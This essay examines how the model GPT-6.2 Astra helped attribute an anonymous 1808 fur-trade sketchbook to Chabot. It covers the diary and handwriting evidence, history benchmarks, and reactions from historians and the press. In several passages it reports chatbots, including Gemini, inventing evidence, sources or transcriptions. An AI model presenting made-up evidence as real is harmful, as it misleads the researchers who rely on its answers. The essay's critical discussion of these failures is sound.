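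A specialist would first ask how common each feature was. Many writers of the period curled the stem of a d back to the left, so the curl alone is weak evidence, but this artist also drew the tail out over the whole word, which is unusual. The specialist would then look for differences, because two people can share several striking habits but rarely agree in everything, including letter proportions, the joins between letters, and where the writer lifts the pen. The specialist would also allow for natural variation, since someone writing a caption under a finished watercolour takes more care than someone filling a diary in a tent.

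The captions are a small sample, probably a few hundred words at most, including the labels on buildings. The place names should help because the diary probably contains the same ones, even if Chabot wrote it in French. An examiner could then compare one "St. Joseph" with another. The microfilm shows letter shapes but not ink colour, and it shows pen pressure poorly, so the original pages would be better if they still exist.

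To guard against expectation, another historian could give an examiner the captions and unlabelled samples from several people, including Chabot, McGillivray and McKay. If the examiner picked Chabot's diary, that would be much stronger evidence than the current match, which was made by one person who already knew the answer.

Even a perfect match would not be conclusive, because the diary may be in someone else's hand, for instance if a secretary or relative made a clean copy. A signed letter by Chabot would settle whether the handwriting is his, and there may be one among the letters associated with the diary.

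The captions are the other difficulty, because the person who wrote them may not have drawn the pictures. A traveller could label drawings that a companion had given him, and owners and relatives also added captions to albums years later. Matching handwriting would therefore show that Chabot had labelled the sketchbook, and probably owned it, but someone else could still be the artist. A mismatch wouldn't rule Chabot out either, since he could have drawn the pictures and let a friend with better English write the captions.

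### "I made a sketch"

Radar Digital reports that in his diary entry for 18 June 1808, Chabot recorded his arrival at Fort St. Joseph and wrote "I made a sketch". He also described the view, which appears on a page of the sketchbook.

This entry is stronger evidence than the rest because it concerns the drawing itself. Chabot wrote that he drew a particular fort on a particular day. McGillivray was on the same route, but that gives no reason to think he drew. Chabot also had no reason to make this up, since he was writing for himself or his family more than two centuries before anyone compared the diary with the sketchbook at Yale. The entry also played no part in the choice of Chabot as the likely artist.

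The diary also suggests that Chabot drew the pictures as well as captioning them. If he had only labelled a companion's pictures, he would have had no particular reason to mention a sketch of his own at the same place.

However, the strength of the diary entry as evidence depends more on Chabot's full description than on the four words that Radar Digital quotes. Plenty of educated travellers sketched, and a fort at the end of a long stretch of lake was an obvious subject. Travellers arrived by canoe, so a description of a picture of the fort from the landing place would match almost any sketch made on arrival. Coincidence becomes hard to believe if Chabot described a less obvious viewpoint, or details that also appear in the picture, such as a boat on the beach and a roofless building. Archaeologists could use the fort's foundations to work out roughly where the artist stood and compare that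 spot with the one in the diary.

The quoted phrase "I made a sketch" may be a translation, since Radar Digital publishes its article in English, Portuguese and Spanish, and Chabot may have written in French. The English is unambiguous, but a French original might mean that he had a sketch made, which would point to someone else as the artist.

A companion may also have drawn the same view beside Chabot. Travellers in a party often did this, and amateurs copied each other's work. The sketchbook could then be the companion's, and Chabot's own sketch could be lost. One diary entry isn't enough to rule this out, but it becomes unlikely if the handwriting in the sketchbook is also Chabot's, because he would then have had to label his companion's drawing and lose his own.

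More entries of the same kind would strengthen the case. If Chabot mentioned sketching at five other places and the sketchbook had drawings of all five, it would be very hard to argue that the artist was a companion with identical habits. If he mentioned several drawings that are not in the sketchbook, that would weaken the link only a little, because he may have used loose sheets or a second book. A drawing of a place he never visited would be a serious problem for the attribution, unless he had copied it from someone else.

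Forgery is a remote possibility. A forger would have had to know the diary and draw views of vanished buildings that agreed with it. Forgers usually want to sell a work for more money, and one with that motive would surely have put Chabot's name in the sketchbook.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A short calculation shows how much each piece of evidence adds and how easily a researcher can count the same evidence twice. The numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real probabilities, and different starting values would give different results.

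Suppose that before opening the diary, a researcher divides 100 points among three possible artists: 50 to Chabot, 10 to a companion in his canoes, and 40 to some other traveller. For each piece of evidence, the researcher estimates how probable it would be if each candidate were the artist, and multiplies that candidate's points by that probability. Chabot's share is then his points divided by the total.

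A careless researcher might start with 50 points for Chabot and 50 for all the rivals, treated as one group. If the artist was someone else, Chabot's diary might match the sketchbook's dates by luck one time in ten, and its places one time in ten. Multiplying the two gives one in a hundred, which leaves the rivals with half a point against Chabot's 50 and raises Chabot's share to 99%.

The multiplication is wrong because dates and places are not independent. Two canoes at Chaudière Falls in the same week follow the same river and pass nearly the same places in the same order. Once the dates agree, the places might agree by chance half the time, not one time in ten. The rivals then keep 2.5 points, and Chabot's share is 95%.

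That is still too high, because it assumes a companion's sketchbook would match Chabot's diary only by luck. A companion's sketchbook would certainly agree with the diary on dates and places, so the companion keeps all 10 points. The other traveller falls from 40 to 2. Chabot's share is now 50 out of 62, or 81%. The better calculation gives a 19% chance of error, compared with the careless researcher's 1%, and most of the difference comes from the possibility that a companion made the sketchbook.

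Suppose next that a stranger's handwriting would look this similar one time in twenty. If a companion made the drawings, Chabot may still have written the captions. With a one-in-five chance of that, and a one-in-twenty chance of a similar hand otherwise, the overall probability of a match is 24%.

In the entry of 18 June, the researcher should count only the sketch and the view as evidence, since Chabot's arrival at the fort is part of the itinerary. There might be a one-in-two chance that Chabot would mention the drawing if he was the artist, and a one-in-fifty chance that his diary would describe a sketch of the same view if someone else was.

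| Evidence included | Chabot | A companion | Another traveller | Chabot's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% |
| Dates | 50 | 10 | 4 | 78% |
| Places as well | 50 | 10 | 2 | 81% |
| Handwriting as well | 50 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 95% |
| The 18 June entry as well | 25 | 0.048 | 0.002 | 99.8% |

Chabot's points halve in the last row because even the actual artist might not have mentioned the drawing. The other candidates lose a far larger fraction of their points, so his share of the total still rises.

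The itinerary and the 18 June entry alone give Chabot a share of 99%, compared with 95% for the itinerary and the handwriting. The 99% assumes that another person's sketch would have fitted the description one time in fifty. If the view was the obvious one from the landing place, and that chance was one in five, Chabot's share falls to 91%, or 98% with the handwriting added.

The two kinds of evidence support each other well, but they are not completely independent, because both depend on Chabot having written the diary himself. If a companion wrote it and it ended up among Chabot's papers, the handwriting and the words would both point to the companion. The diary's authorship therefore needs its own check, even though an archive and a historian of the exiles have both treated the diary as Chabot's.

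### Where the attribution stands

Humphries's view that the evidence settles the question seems reasonable if the description of the fort matches the drawing as closely as he found. Most of the remaining doubts depend on unusual events, such as a companion drawing the same view and then letting Chabot write the captions.

According to 凤凰网's report on the Business Insider interview, *破解200年谜团！历史学家：AI存在局限性，对它很矛盾* (2026), a Yale librarian whom Humphries contacted welcomed the finding, but the university had not acted on it. Yale did not answer Business Insider's request for comment. The interview took place only a day after Humphries's first post, and a library normally wants to look at the evidence before it changes a record, so this does not suggest that the library doubted him.

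The library also wouldn't have to be certain of the name before adding it to the catalogue. A cataloguer can enter Chabot as the attributed artist and add a note saying who proposed the name and why. A reader who searches for Chabot would then find the sketchbook, and a later researcher could still see that the name came from a comparison, not a signature.

None of Humphries, Zettek or Patterson is known to have published a journal article on the attribution. For now, a historian who wants to cite it has to use a blog post or a news report.

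A full publication would need to let readers make the comparison themselves. Photographs of the captions beside matching words from the diary would be most useful, chosen to show differences as well as similarities. A handwriting specialist should give an opinion on whether one person wrote both. The drawing of Fort St. Joseph should appear next to the whole entry for 18 June, transcribed in its original language and translated if necessary. Readers also need the diary entries for the three dated drawings and for the spring, which could rule out a companion as the artist.

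The article should explain where the original diary is, how it came into the Lafayette Collection, and why its author must be the vicomte. It could also list every mention of drawing in the diary, with the matching sketchbook page or a note that there is none. The list would take a few days to make once the diary has been fully transcribed, and historians of the fur trade will want the transcription anyway.

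## What the result shows about the model

### What the 22 minutes cover

The 22 minutes run from Humphries's prompt to the answer that named Chabot and recommended consulting the diary. Humphries had already found the sketchbook in Yale's catalogue, obtained scans, chosen the question and looked online for an existing solution. Afterwards he ordered reproductions of the diary, waited for them and compared them with the sketchbook. He told TechCrunch on 30 November 2026 that the write-up took him about three working days.

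The time he spent on the diary is unknown. At ten minutes a page, reading all 162 pages would have taken 27 hours, but he may have read only the entries he needed.

The time the model saved depends on how long the search would have taken by hand. Suppose a historian needs 40 hours to find Chabot and the diary, 27 to read the diary and 24 to write up the result, a total of 91 hours. Replacing the search with a 22-minute run cuts the total to about 51 hours, a saving of 44%. If the search would have taken 400 hours, the saving is 89%. Neither Humphries nor the Ontario researchers are known to have counted their hours, so the real saving is unknown.

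Calendar time is a poor substitute for hours worked. Humphries asks in his December post how historians can keep pace with agents that do "years of work in a few minutes", but a question can stay open for years while people work on it only occasionally. A curator who spent one four-hour afternoon a month for two years trying to identify the artist would have worked 96 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. That is still about 260 times as long as the run.

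The time for the human searches may also include weeks of waiting for libraries and archives to reply, while the model's time includes no such waiting because its run ended when somebody had to write to an archive.

### Whether a person could have done it

Humphries first doubted that a human could replicate the model's work. 凤凰网 reported that Humphries then said people could do it but would need years. The two statements are compatible if the first was about speed rather than ability.

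Whether checking the names would take years depends on how much time the historian has. If the records contain 300 names and each takes half an hour to check, the job takes 150 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. A professor who can spare an hour a week would need nearly three years. But many names would take only a minute or two, because a clerk who spent the whole summer at an inland post, for example, is easy to exclude.

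If the model considered 300 names in 22 minutes, it had about four seconds for each, so it either checked many at once or dropped most of them on very little evidence. An experienced historian would also drop most of them quickly. But the final answer wouldn't show whether the model had wrongly dismissed an artist, which is one more reason to test the name against a document like the diary.

### How often it works

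The model gave only tentative guesses about some of the other fur-trade documents Humphries tried, and its success rate can't be calculated without knowing the number of attempts.

The sketchbook alone can't show how often the model succeeds. A model that always identified the artist would succeed on its first attempt, but a model that was right one time in twenty sometimes would too. Selective reporting makes the problem worse, because a striking success is more likely to get a blog post than a vague guess. If a historian tried ten questions and the model had a 10% chance on each, there would be a 65% chance of at least one success to report.

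Failure is also hard to define. Some makers can't be identified from any surviving record, and for those the best answer is a tentative guess or no guess, while a confident wrong name is much worse. A useful success rate would therefore separate right names, wrong names and hedged answers, and include the model's confidence in each answer.

GPT-6.2 Astra's cryptic prose, which Humphries compares to "a formal legal disclaimer" written in a friendly, colloquial tone, would make that counting harder. A hurried reader could mistake a heavily qualified guess for an identification, or reject a correct answer because it looked wrong. Humphries found the underlying work sound, but he can only know this for tasks whose results he could check, and he has nothing to check an attribution against when a document's author is unknown.

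A proper test would need anonymous works whose makers are known to someone but not named online. Museums have such cases in their files, as the one in Fort William did. A researcher could collect fifty of them, add some works whose makers probably can't be identified, and ask the model about each work several times. The sketchbook happened to be such a case because Zettek and Patterson had not published their answer, and the model identified the artist correctly.

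### Whether the answer was already available

The sketchbook, Frobisher's diary and Reboul's thesis were all public, but the attribution itself was reportedly not online, so the model is unlikely to have simply looked up Chabot's name or remembered it from training. Both possibilities are hard to rule out completely, because a museum visitor could have posted a photograph of a label, or the bookseller's description could have contained a guess.

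The model could still have remembered the pieces of evidence, such as the thesis or a book that quotes Frobisher's entry, rather than found them during the run. Either way, its contribution was connecting them to the sketchbook, which as far as anyone knows only the two men in Ontario had done before.

The distinction matters more for predicting what the model can do next. A model that relies on memory should do worse with records that few websites mention, while one that relies on search should manage as long as it can open them. *INDRA* (2026), which presents a tool for searching the archives of the tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical industries, treats the distinction as a central problem because researchers need to know which conclusions come from the archive and which from the model's training. The tool labels the source of each statement and verifies quotations before answering.

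Even the logs of a run may not show where a model got its information. *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, broke a German Enigma message of 10 July 1941 that earlier attempts had failed to decipher. Frode Weierud, who researches historical codes, studied the logs afterwards. The model had apparently noticed a note on his website about newly found radio messages in the German federal archives. It also gave correct references for two archive files that were not on the site, and Weierud could not tell where it had got them.

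Two simple experiments would help show how the model identified the artist. In the first, it would get the catalogue description without the pictures. If it still named Chabot, the drawings had contributed little beyond the year and the route. In the second, it would get the pictures but no access to the web, so a correct answer would have to come from memory. *Pothen* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a control like the first when testing models on museum objects. For the two models also tested without images, adding the picture raised scores for culture, period and place of origin by 12.6 to 32.2 percentage points, so those models were getting information from it.

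Anyone who repeats the original run now also has to block pages published since 24 November 2026, because Humphries's post and the news reports contain the answer.

### The ledger and other problems with a check

Humphries had the model do a more ordinary historical task, correcting the daybook of Shipboy & Henry, merchants in Albany, New York, in the 1750s. The daybook shows why some old documents suit these models. It has 8,002 transcribed rows, or about 23 per page image.

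One entry, which Humphries had earlier given to Google's Gemini 3 model, shows how the arithmetic helps. *Generative AI and History in 2025*, a historian's review of the year, gives the line as one loaf of sugar, "145", at 1/4, for a total of 0 19 1. The price is one shilling and four pence, or 16 pence, a pound. If "145" meant 145 pounds of sugar, the bill would be £9 13s. 4d. Gemini read it as 14 pounds 5 ounces, which costs exactly 229 pence, or 19 shillings and a penny. If a clerk misread any of these figures, the line would no longer add up.

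Checking the sums can't catch errors in a customer's name or the kind of goods. The merchant may also have made mistakes, which a careless correction would remove from the transcription. A person would need to compare a random sample of rows with the images to estimate how many errors remained. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra finished more of the job than GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5, which is good evidence that it can keep up careful work over thousands of small steps.

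An answer about the ledger can be checked against the ledger itself, but the diary that could confirm the sketchbook's artist was on microfilm in an archive. Two months before Humphries's post, Breen wrote that a suitable problem should above all have a solution that someone can clearly prove or disprove. He also wanted the data to be fully digitised and experts to have already identified the question. Among the best prospects, he listed findings that specialists have reported in separate small fields but nobody has connected. The sketchbook closely fits that description, except that the diary had not been digitised.

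Two of Breen's own experiments show why it matters whether a model's answer can be checked. GPT-6 Astra identified the French alchemical text from which Isaac Newton had freely translated a passage into Latin, and anyone who reads both languages can check this by comparing the two texts. It also concluded that the supposedly coded book of John Dee, an Elizabethan occultist, was almost entirely nonsense syllables. Breen finds this sensible, but it is much harder to confirm, because the model could have missed a real code.

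### The Florence baptistery

A year before GPT-6.2 Astra identified the sketchbook's artist, the writer Elon Danziger tried a similar experiment with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. After years of research, he had concluded that Pope Gregory VII led the project to build the Baptistery of San Giovanni in Florence after his election in 1073. He gave the chatbots parts of the investigation, and none of them reached his conclusion. DT Next's *Cracking the mystery* reprints his December 2025 New York Times essay about the Baptistery.

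One step was to doubt the common belief that an earlier pope, Nicholas II, had consecrated the baptistery in 1059, an event with no known record. With some nudging, ChatGPT and Claude found the discrepancy but did not treat it as suspicious. Gemini invented evidence that resolved it. When Danziger asked what to read, none of the chatbots suggested a 2006 book by Guido Tigler that dates the building unusually late. Danziger rejected that date, but the book had made him question the accepted one.

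GPT-6.2 Astra connected a merchant's dinner engagements with a footnote about a French exile, which led to the artist of the Yale sketchbook. His conclusion that drawing new connections was far beyond current AI no longer holds.

Danziger's narrower point about accepted opinions is harder to dismiss. He had to reject something most scholars believed, while the model had no published theory about the sketchbook to overturn. But he graded the chatbots against his own interpretation. He offers no document for it as direct as Chabot's diary, so a model that disagreed with him was not necessarily wrong. Repeating his test with a 2026 model would be hard to judge, because he published his discovery in 2024 and the model could find it.

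### Benchmarks

*Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey published in June 2026, found that reasoning models were largely untested in history and archaeology. Most existing tests used models older or smaller than GPT-6.2 Astra, so these tests are more useful for seeing where models go wrong than for estimating how good the best ones are now.

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 400 questions about the Chinese imperial examinations, which selected officials for over 1,300 years. Historians wrote the questions and an average of 27 scoring criteria for each, and an AI judge decided which criteria each answer met. The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 28 out of 100 on explaining terms, presenting facts and reasoning from evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 14 in its more deliberate "thinking" mode.

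A model loses points for expected facts it leaves out as well as for false statements, so a score of 28 doesn't mean that 72% of the answer was false. Scores also depended a lot on the prompt's wording. A prompt in a more professional style doubled the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 13 to 26, and the best result with any prompt was 36.

The models were weakest at reconciling conflicting records and views. Most met between 2% and 12% of the criteria for this ability, and the best met 23%, but these figures are imprecise because there were only 97 criteria. Identifying the sketchbook's artist required little of this ability, since the known records agreed about where Chabot was. It would have been a better test if one diary had put him at Chaudière Falls and another in Quebec on the same day.

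Gao and colleagues also compared the models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students. The best models were competitive on historical reasoning but did far worse on terms and facts than historians who had reference books. In Humphries's test the model could look facts up, which probably helped it where these models were weakest.

Jiang and colleagues tested something closer to attribution by asking nine models to give the title, culture, period, origin and creator of 750 museum objects, each from a picture alone. The models got between 36% and 50% of the individual fields right, but got all five right for only 2% to 8% of the objects. When a model matched the creator, it had at least one other field wrong 84% of the time. *CArtBench* (2026) likewise found that nine models performed close to chance when judging the authenticity of similar-looking Chinese artworks. Chabot had no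 known body of signed work to compare, so the model could hardly have identified him from the drawings alone and needed written records.

*TRACE* (2026) uses 1,752 questions in French to measure whether a system retrieves the right historical documents. A combination of standard search tools, costing about two cents a question, beat several more elaborate systems, including some that used AI agents. So part of the skill that looks like detective work may be good searching.

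A historian couldn't tell from any of these scores whether to believe the next attribution. *Chronos* (2026), which proposes an AI assistant for historians, argues that a single number can rarely measure the most important contributions to history, and that experts have to judge them. An attribution is easier to judge than most because the name is either right or wrong, but someone still has to read the evidence.

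### How such attributions fail

A historian who receives a name from a model can look for the following problems, roughly in this order.

- The model invents a source, as Gemini did for the baptistery. The archive can't find the reference, or the page exists but the passage isn't on it. Chabot's diary passed this check when the reproductions arrived.
- The source is real, but the model knows it only through somebody's summary. In a test in September 2025, ChatGPT invented no citations but cited a journal article through a blog post that excerpted another post about a discussion of the article, according to *Generative AI and History in 2025*. The link leads to a summary, and the original may be more cautious.
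- The name is plausible but nothing tests it. The answer mentions no document that could rule the candidate out, and the historian should ask for one before doing anything else.
- The model goes by style. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a model correctly named an American porcelain maker but called the piece European because it looked European. The parts of the answer contradict each other.
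- The model misreads the handwriting, or makes up a text. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) reports that GPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1 produced invented transcriptions of medieval court records, while Gemini 3 Pro did well on some cases and failed badly on others. Its accuracy also changed when it tried the same case again, so a second transcription is a quick first check. Two matching transcriptions can still share a mistake, and someone should read the names and dates in the image.
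- A transcription is too smooth. Models that read images can fill in unclear words from what usually comes next, as *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) warns about damaged historical documents. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), an AI correction changed the Latin "possessores", which was right, to the Spanish "poseedores". Modern spellings and perfect sentences where the page is stained are bad signs. An unusual surname could turn into a common one in the same way.
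- Two people become one. Noble families reused names and titles, and a model may give a son his father's regiment. The dates then don't fit a single life, for example if an officer receives his commission at the age of six.
- The answer leaves out the evidence against the candidate. It reads as if every record agreed, and no rival appears. A historian can ask who the second-best candidate is and which document favours him, then check that document first.

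## How historians, archivists and the AI industry responded

### OpenAI and the press

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reposted the finding within two days and praised the model for solving a major historical mystery, according to 凤凰网. Other people in the technology industry posted congratulations on X or wrote that they were amazed. These reactions are weak evidence of the finding's importance. OpenAI had released the model only a week earlier, and Brockman had an obvious interest in good news about it.

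Calling this puzzle "major" also exaggerates its importance. Humphries himself calls the sketchbook "not a particularly well-known document". Specialists in the fur trade have good reason to care about it, but few other people had probably heard of it before November.

TechRadar published Nield's article the day after Humphries's post, with the summary line "After the 'mathocalypse', we now have robo-historians". "Mathocalypse" is a nickname for the series of mathematical problems that AI solved in quick succession in 2026. Several outlets got details of the sketchbook story wrong, and one overstatement came from Humphries.

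| Claim | Source | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Humphries wrote the thesis that cites the diary | Geekweek | Juliette Reboul wrote it, at the University of Leeds |
| The model's name is "ChatGPT-6.2 Astra" | Nield | The model is GPT-6.2 Astra, and ChatGPT is the app in which Humphries used it |
| Experts called the puzzle "almost impossible" | Nield | Humphries is the only expert known to have said anything similar |
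| The mystery had lasted two centuries | 凤凰网, Radar Digital | The earliest known search began in 2022 |
| The diary was unknown | Radar Digital | Reboul had cited it in 2014, and Zettek had also found it |
| The model can research open historical problems "from end to end" | Humphries | Humphries had to obtain the diary and compare it with the sketchbook, and two people had already solved the problem |

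The mistake about the thesis matters most because it misrepresents what the model achieved. If Humphries had written the thesis, he would have known about Chabot's diary for years, and the model would only have pointed him to a footnote he wrote himself.

"End to end" is in the subtitle of Humphries's first post, so many readers will have seen it before they saw any details.

Nield, 凤凰网 and Radar Digital had all published their articles by 26 November, eleven days before Humphries reported that Zettek and Patterson had identified the artist before the model did. Someone who read only those articles would still think the model was first.

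### Historians and archivists

Business Insider interviewed Humphries by telephone on 25 November. In 凤凰网's report on that interview, historians come across as much calmer about AI than mathematicians. Some mathematicians had abused an Anthropic employee over a joke in a proof, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz had wept on the podcast *The Daily*. The historians asked Humphries how he had done the research, and joked that "Chabot" sounds like "chatbot". Humphries later said he regretted missing the pun. Some historians also pointed out that people could have done the same work, as Humphries himself had said.

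The contrast between historians and mathematicians is based on a few incidents and some unnamed historians, only a day after the finding came out. The two groups were also reacting to very different news. Mathematicians had just seen AI prove the Riemann hypothesis, which many of them considered the most important open question in their field, while historians had learned who drew an obscure album. The historians' calm response doesn't show how they would respond if AI produced a convincing new account of the causes of the First World War.

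Historians had been arguing about AI for some time. In September, Clifford (2026) wrote in *How Do We Talk about LLMs?* that generative AI had caused "multiple fractures" in universities and among historians, and that anger at the technology companies made it hard to have a conversation. Clifford had earlier replaced the research essay in a second-year course with a map project, hoping that students would learn something from making the map even if they used AI. By 2026 a student could have Claude build the whole map in a web browser, and Clifford was redesigning the course for the third time.

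Edward Dunsworth, who teaches history at McGill University, had described the division a few weeks earlier in *Teaching Against AI* (Dunsworth, 2026). He called the historians who had embraced generative AI a "small but vocal minority" and wrote that many others were trying to protect their students' ability to learn and reason. This was one teacher's impression, not a count. Humphries, who writes a blog called *Generative History*, would presumably belong to the minority.

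Clifford and Dunsworth were mainly worried about teaching, and the sketchbook has little to do with that. A historian could accept the attribution to Chabot, use a model to search old diaries, and still forbid students to use one for their essays. The friendly questions Humphries received therefore don't rule out a lot of hostility to AI among historians.

The coverage mentions only one archivist or librarian, an unnamed one at Yale who welcomed the finding. But such cases also affect archives' work. When a run ends with a recommendation to read a manuscript, the historian may order copies, and staff then have to find the microfilm and reproduce it. If many historians start to work this way, archives will get more requests, including some for documents that a model has invented. They will also hear about connections between their collections and other libraries' that their own staff had no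 time to look for.

### Whether the task was typical of history

The main disagreement was over how much one sketchbook can show about historical research in general. Humphries argued in November that the model had worked as historians do, by reading sources, developing a hypothesis from limited evidence and making a case for it. He therefore considered the sketchbook a narrow example but "representative of the historical research process as a whole". He also thought that history might now be where mathematics had been around the start of 2026.

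Some readers, whom Humphries doesn't name, objected that the task was not representative of what historians do. The case for their view is that the question of who drew a sketchbook has one right answer, which a document such as Chabot's diary can confirm. Most of the history that people read is interpretation, which can rarely be confirmed this way.

Humphries also calls the puzzle "bounded" in his December post. He chose the puzzle because anyone could tell whether the answer was right, which is the same reason critics discount it. He and the critics disagree about how much success on a bounded problem shows about the rest of history.

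Humphries describes the model's work fairly, as far as its answer shows. His description of historians is also accurate but very broad, since doctors diagnosing an illness and mechanics looking for a fault also collect evidence, form a hypothesis and argue for it. He accepts this and takes it as a sign that AI will affect many other kinds of work. But this breadth weakens the claim that the sketchbook is representative, because tasks can involve the same steps and still differ enormously in difficulty.

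To judge whether the North West Company's trade had left the First Nations around Lake Superior better or worse off by 1808, a historian has to decide what "better off" means, and for whom. Traders wrote most of the surviving papers, so the historian must also work out what they failed to notice or preferred not to record. Chabot's diary would be useful, but he travelled as a guest of the company and saw what his hosts showed him. Two careful historians could read all the same documents and still disagree in ways that no diary entry would resolve.

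Two weeks before Humphries's post, Breen (2026) argued in *Research taste in history* that models were getting good at "brute force" archival research but still lacked "research taste" in the humanities. He thought they were stuck in an averaged-out point of view, and that eccentric and creative historians would matter more as a result. The sketchbook case fits this argument well. Humphries noticed the sketchbook, was curious about it for four years, and thought its artist was worth identifying before he gave the model the question and had it do the searching.

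However, the line between solving puzzles and interpreting documents is not very sharp. Historians can't interpret a document well until they know who wrote it, when, and whether the writer was there, and they spend much of their time in archives on these questions. Humphries came across the sketchbook while researching who wrote Alexander Henry's memoir, which is the kind of work some critics say historians don't do.

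His December answer is stronger evidence on this point. Zettek, a professional public historian (one who works for museums, parks or other bodies outside universities), had worked on the same question as part of his job. A museum was willing to spend staff time on the task, which was not invented to suit a chatbot. Humphries concludes that the task may represent "at least a type of work that historians tend to do".

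This disproves the claim that identifying the artist isn't real historical work. But the conclusion is much smaller than the one in November, when the sketchbook represented the whole research process. The fact that two museum researchers worked on one attribution doesn't show how common attributions are or whether a model can interpret the diary.

Knowing how much of their time historians spend on bounded questions would help settle this disagreement. If they spend a fifth of it, an AI that answered all those questions instantly would still leave four-fifths of the work. If they spend three-fifths, such an AI would change the job a great deal even if it never learned to interpret anything. A few dozen historians could record their hours for a month, which would help more than another striking discovery.

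### The comparison with mathematics

Humphries's best reason for expecting more is that people have made the same objection before. When AI solved the first Erdős problems, from the many questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, many mathematicians replied that these weren't the kind professionals studied. Many software engineers said AI could only write routine code. AI then moved on to harder problems in both fields. By the time of his November post, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

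In mathematics, the objection that AI could solve only the easy problems was true for less than a year, which should make historians wary of dismissing the sketchbook result just because it is minor.

The comparison is weaker as a forecast, probably because answers in history are harder to check than answers in mathematics. This difference probably matters more here than the one Humphries draws, that mathematics is "deterministic" and history is not. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a company can set a model huge numbers of problems and reward it automatically when it succeeds. A computer can't do the same for an account of why the North West Company lost its independence. A company could pay historians to grade the answers, but that is slow and expensive, and the historians would often disagree.

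The sketchbook doesn't help much with this difficulty, because the question of who drew it had an answer that someone could prove or disprove, which was Breen's first condition. The model's success is good evidence that AI will solve other checkable problems in history, such as authorship, dates and the routes that letters and people took, but only weak evidence about problems with no agreed answer.

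Despite his remarks on taste, Breen expected groups of historians working with the newest models to make many advances in interpretation as well as in knowledge, and he urged AI companies and funding agencies to pay for such projects. Humphries's claim, by contrast, is about a model working alone.

If history really is 11 months behind, AI should be solving some of its major problems by about October 2027. It may be hard to tell whether this has happened. Mathematicians had published lists of important unsolved problems and largely agreed on what would count as a solution. Historians have long-running debates, which usually end without a winner when people lose interest or new documents turn up.

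Humphries wrote in December that nothing guarantees that the experience of mathematics will carry over to the humanities. But he also expected changes in the profession "over the coming months", and in his subtitle he asked how human historians will keep pace with AI and answered "We can't".

### Humphries's reservations

That is much gloomier than what he told Business Insider in November. According to 凤凰网, he said in that interview that the technology had real limits and that he had wanted to point out one thing it could do. He described himself as far more ambivalent about AI than people imagined. He wanted historians to know what the models are good at before the profession goes through the kind of crisis that some people see in mathematics.

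He does not use AI to write and does not think it is ready for deep interpretation. He employs as many graduate students as he did before.

Humphries concedes much of what his critics say about interpretation at present. Both sides seem to agree that a 2026 model can identify the artist of a sketchbook but can't yet write a good book about the fur trade. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how long that limit will last.

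The number of his students is weaker evidence. Universities commit money to graduate students a year or more ahead, and a supervisor may employ them partly to train them as historians. If AI reduces demand for research assistants, short contracts for transcription and searching would probably decline first. Humphries himself used the model for this kind of work, on a ledger and in a search for a name.

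### Who discovered the artist

Zettek and Patterson were the first to identify Chabot, about two years before the model did, but Humphries was the first to publish the name widely. Scholars normally credit a discovery to whoever publishes it first, partly because nobody else can check or use an unpublished result. By that rule, Humphries gets the credit, with a note that others had reached the same answer independently.

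Humphries writes that the two men identified Chabot while they were working on an exhibit that people could see only in person. He doesn't say whether it had already opened with Chabot's name on a label. If it had, they had in a sense published the identification, although only to visitors in Thunder Bay. A dated draft of the label, or an email from 2024 with the name in it, would also be stronger evidence that they identified him first than Zettek's recollection as Humphries reports it.

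Humphries did not insist on the rule. He credited the two men in a new post instead of adding a line to the old one that few readers would have noticed.

The headlines mostly credited the model, which found the name and the footnote. A historian who left it out would be hiding how the work was done. But Humphries did the comparison on which the published case depends, and unlike the model, he can answer a sceptical colleague's questions and withdraw the attribution if it proves wrong. Reboul also deserves credit, because without her footnote the model might have stopped at a plausible name, as Fable 5.2 did.

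If Yale adds Chabot's name to its catalogue, the note could say that Zettek and Patterson attributed the sketchbook to him around 2024, and that Humphries did so independently in 2026 using GPT-6.2 Astra and a diary that Reboul had cited.

### Museum staff and unpublished work

In December Humphries wrote that when people and AI systems work on the same problem, the AI systems "can just outpace the people". The sketchbook is an odd example, because the people finished about two years before the model, although the model did the search faster and Humphries published faster.

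For a museum, the second of these may be the bigger problem. A curator can work out an answer and save it for an exhibit, but a stranger may announce it first after an afternoon with a chatbot. That used to take another specialist with the same interest and months to spare. Now anyone curious about a digitised object can try, probably without knowing that the museum has been working on it.

One remedy is for museum staff to post a short note online when they reach an answer. The name, the two or three best pieces of evidence and a date would be enough to establish priority, and the note could say that the attribution was provisional. If Zettek and Patterson had posted one in 2024, Humphries would probably have found it when he looked for an existing solution. He would then have chosen another problem for his test, and historians would have had the name two years sooner.

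There are reasons not to do this. An exhibit attracts more attention if it includes something new, and a curator may not want to publish a name before finding a document to support it. Other websites and AI models would also repeat a provisional name without the word "provisional". Still, the risk of waiting has grown, and a note takes perhaps a day to write.

Museum staff had said little in public about AI before the finding. Langer (2026), in *What's next for AI and public history?*, reported that the blog of the National Council on Public History, an American professional association, asked for posts about AI in July 2023 and received only two direct responses in just over three years. Langer suspected that many public historians felt ambivalent, or found the possible effects too broad to write about. AI might open up far more sources to researchers or strengthen existing biases, and it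 might free up employees' time or take away their livelihood.

The search for Chabot could support either view of what happens to employees. If a model had given Zettek the name and the footnote in 2023, he would have had more time for the diary and the exhibit. But a museum director short of money might conclude that the park no longer needed a curator who does research. That would be a mistake in this case, because the staff at Fort William knew they had already solved the problem, and no model could find that online.
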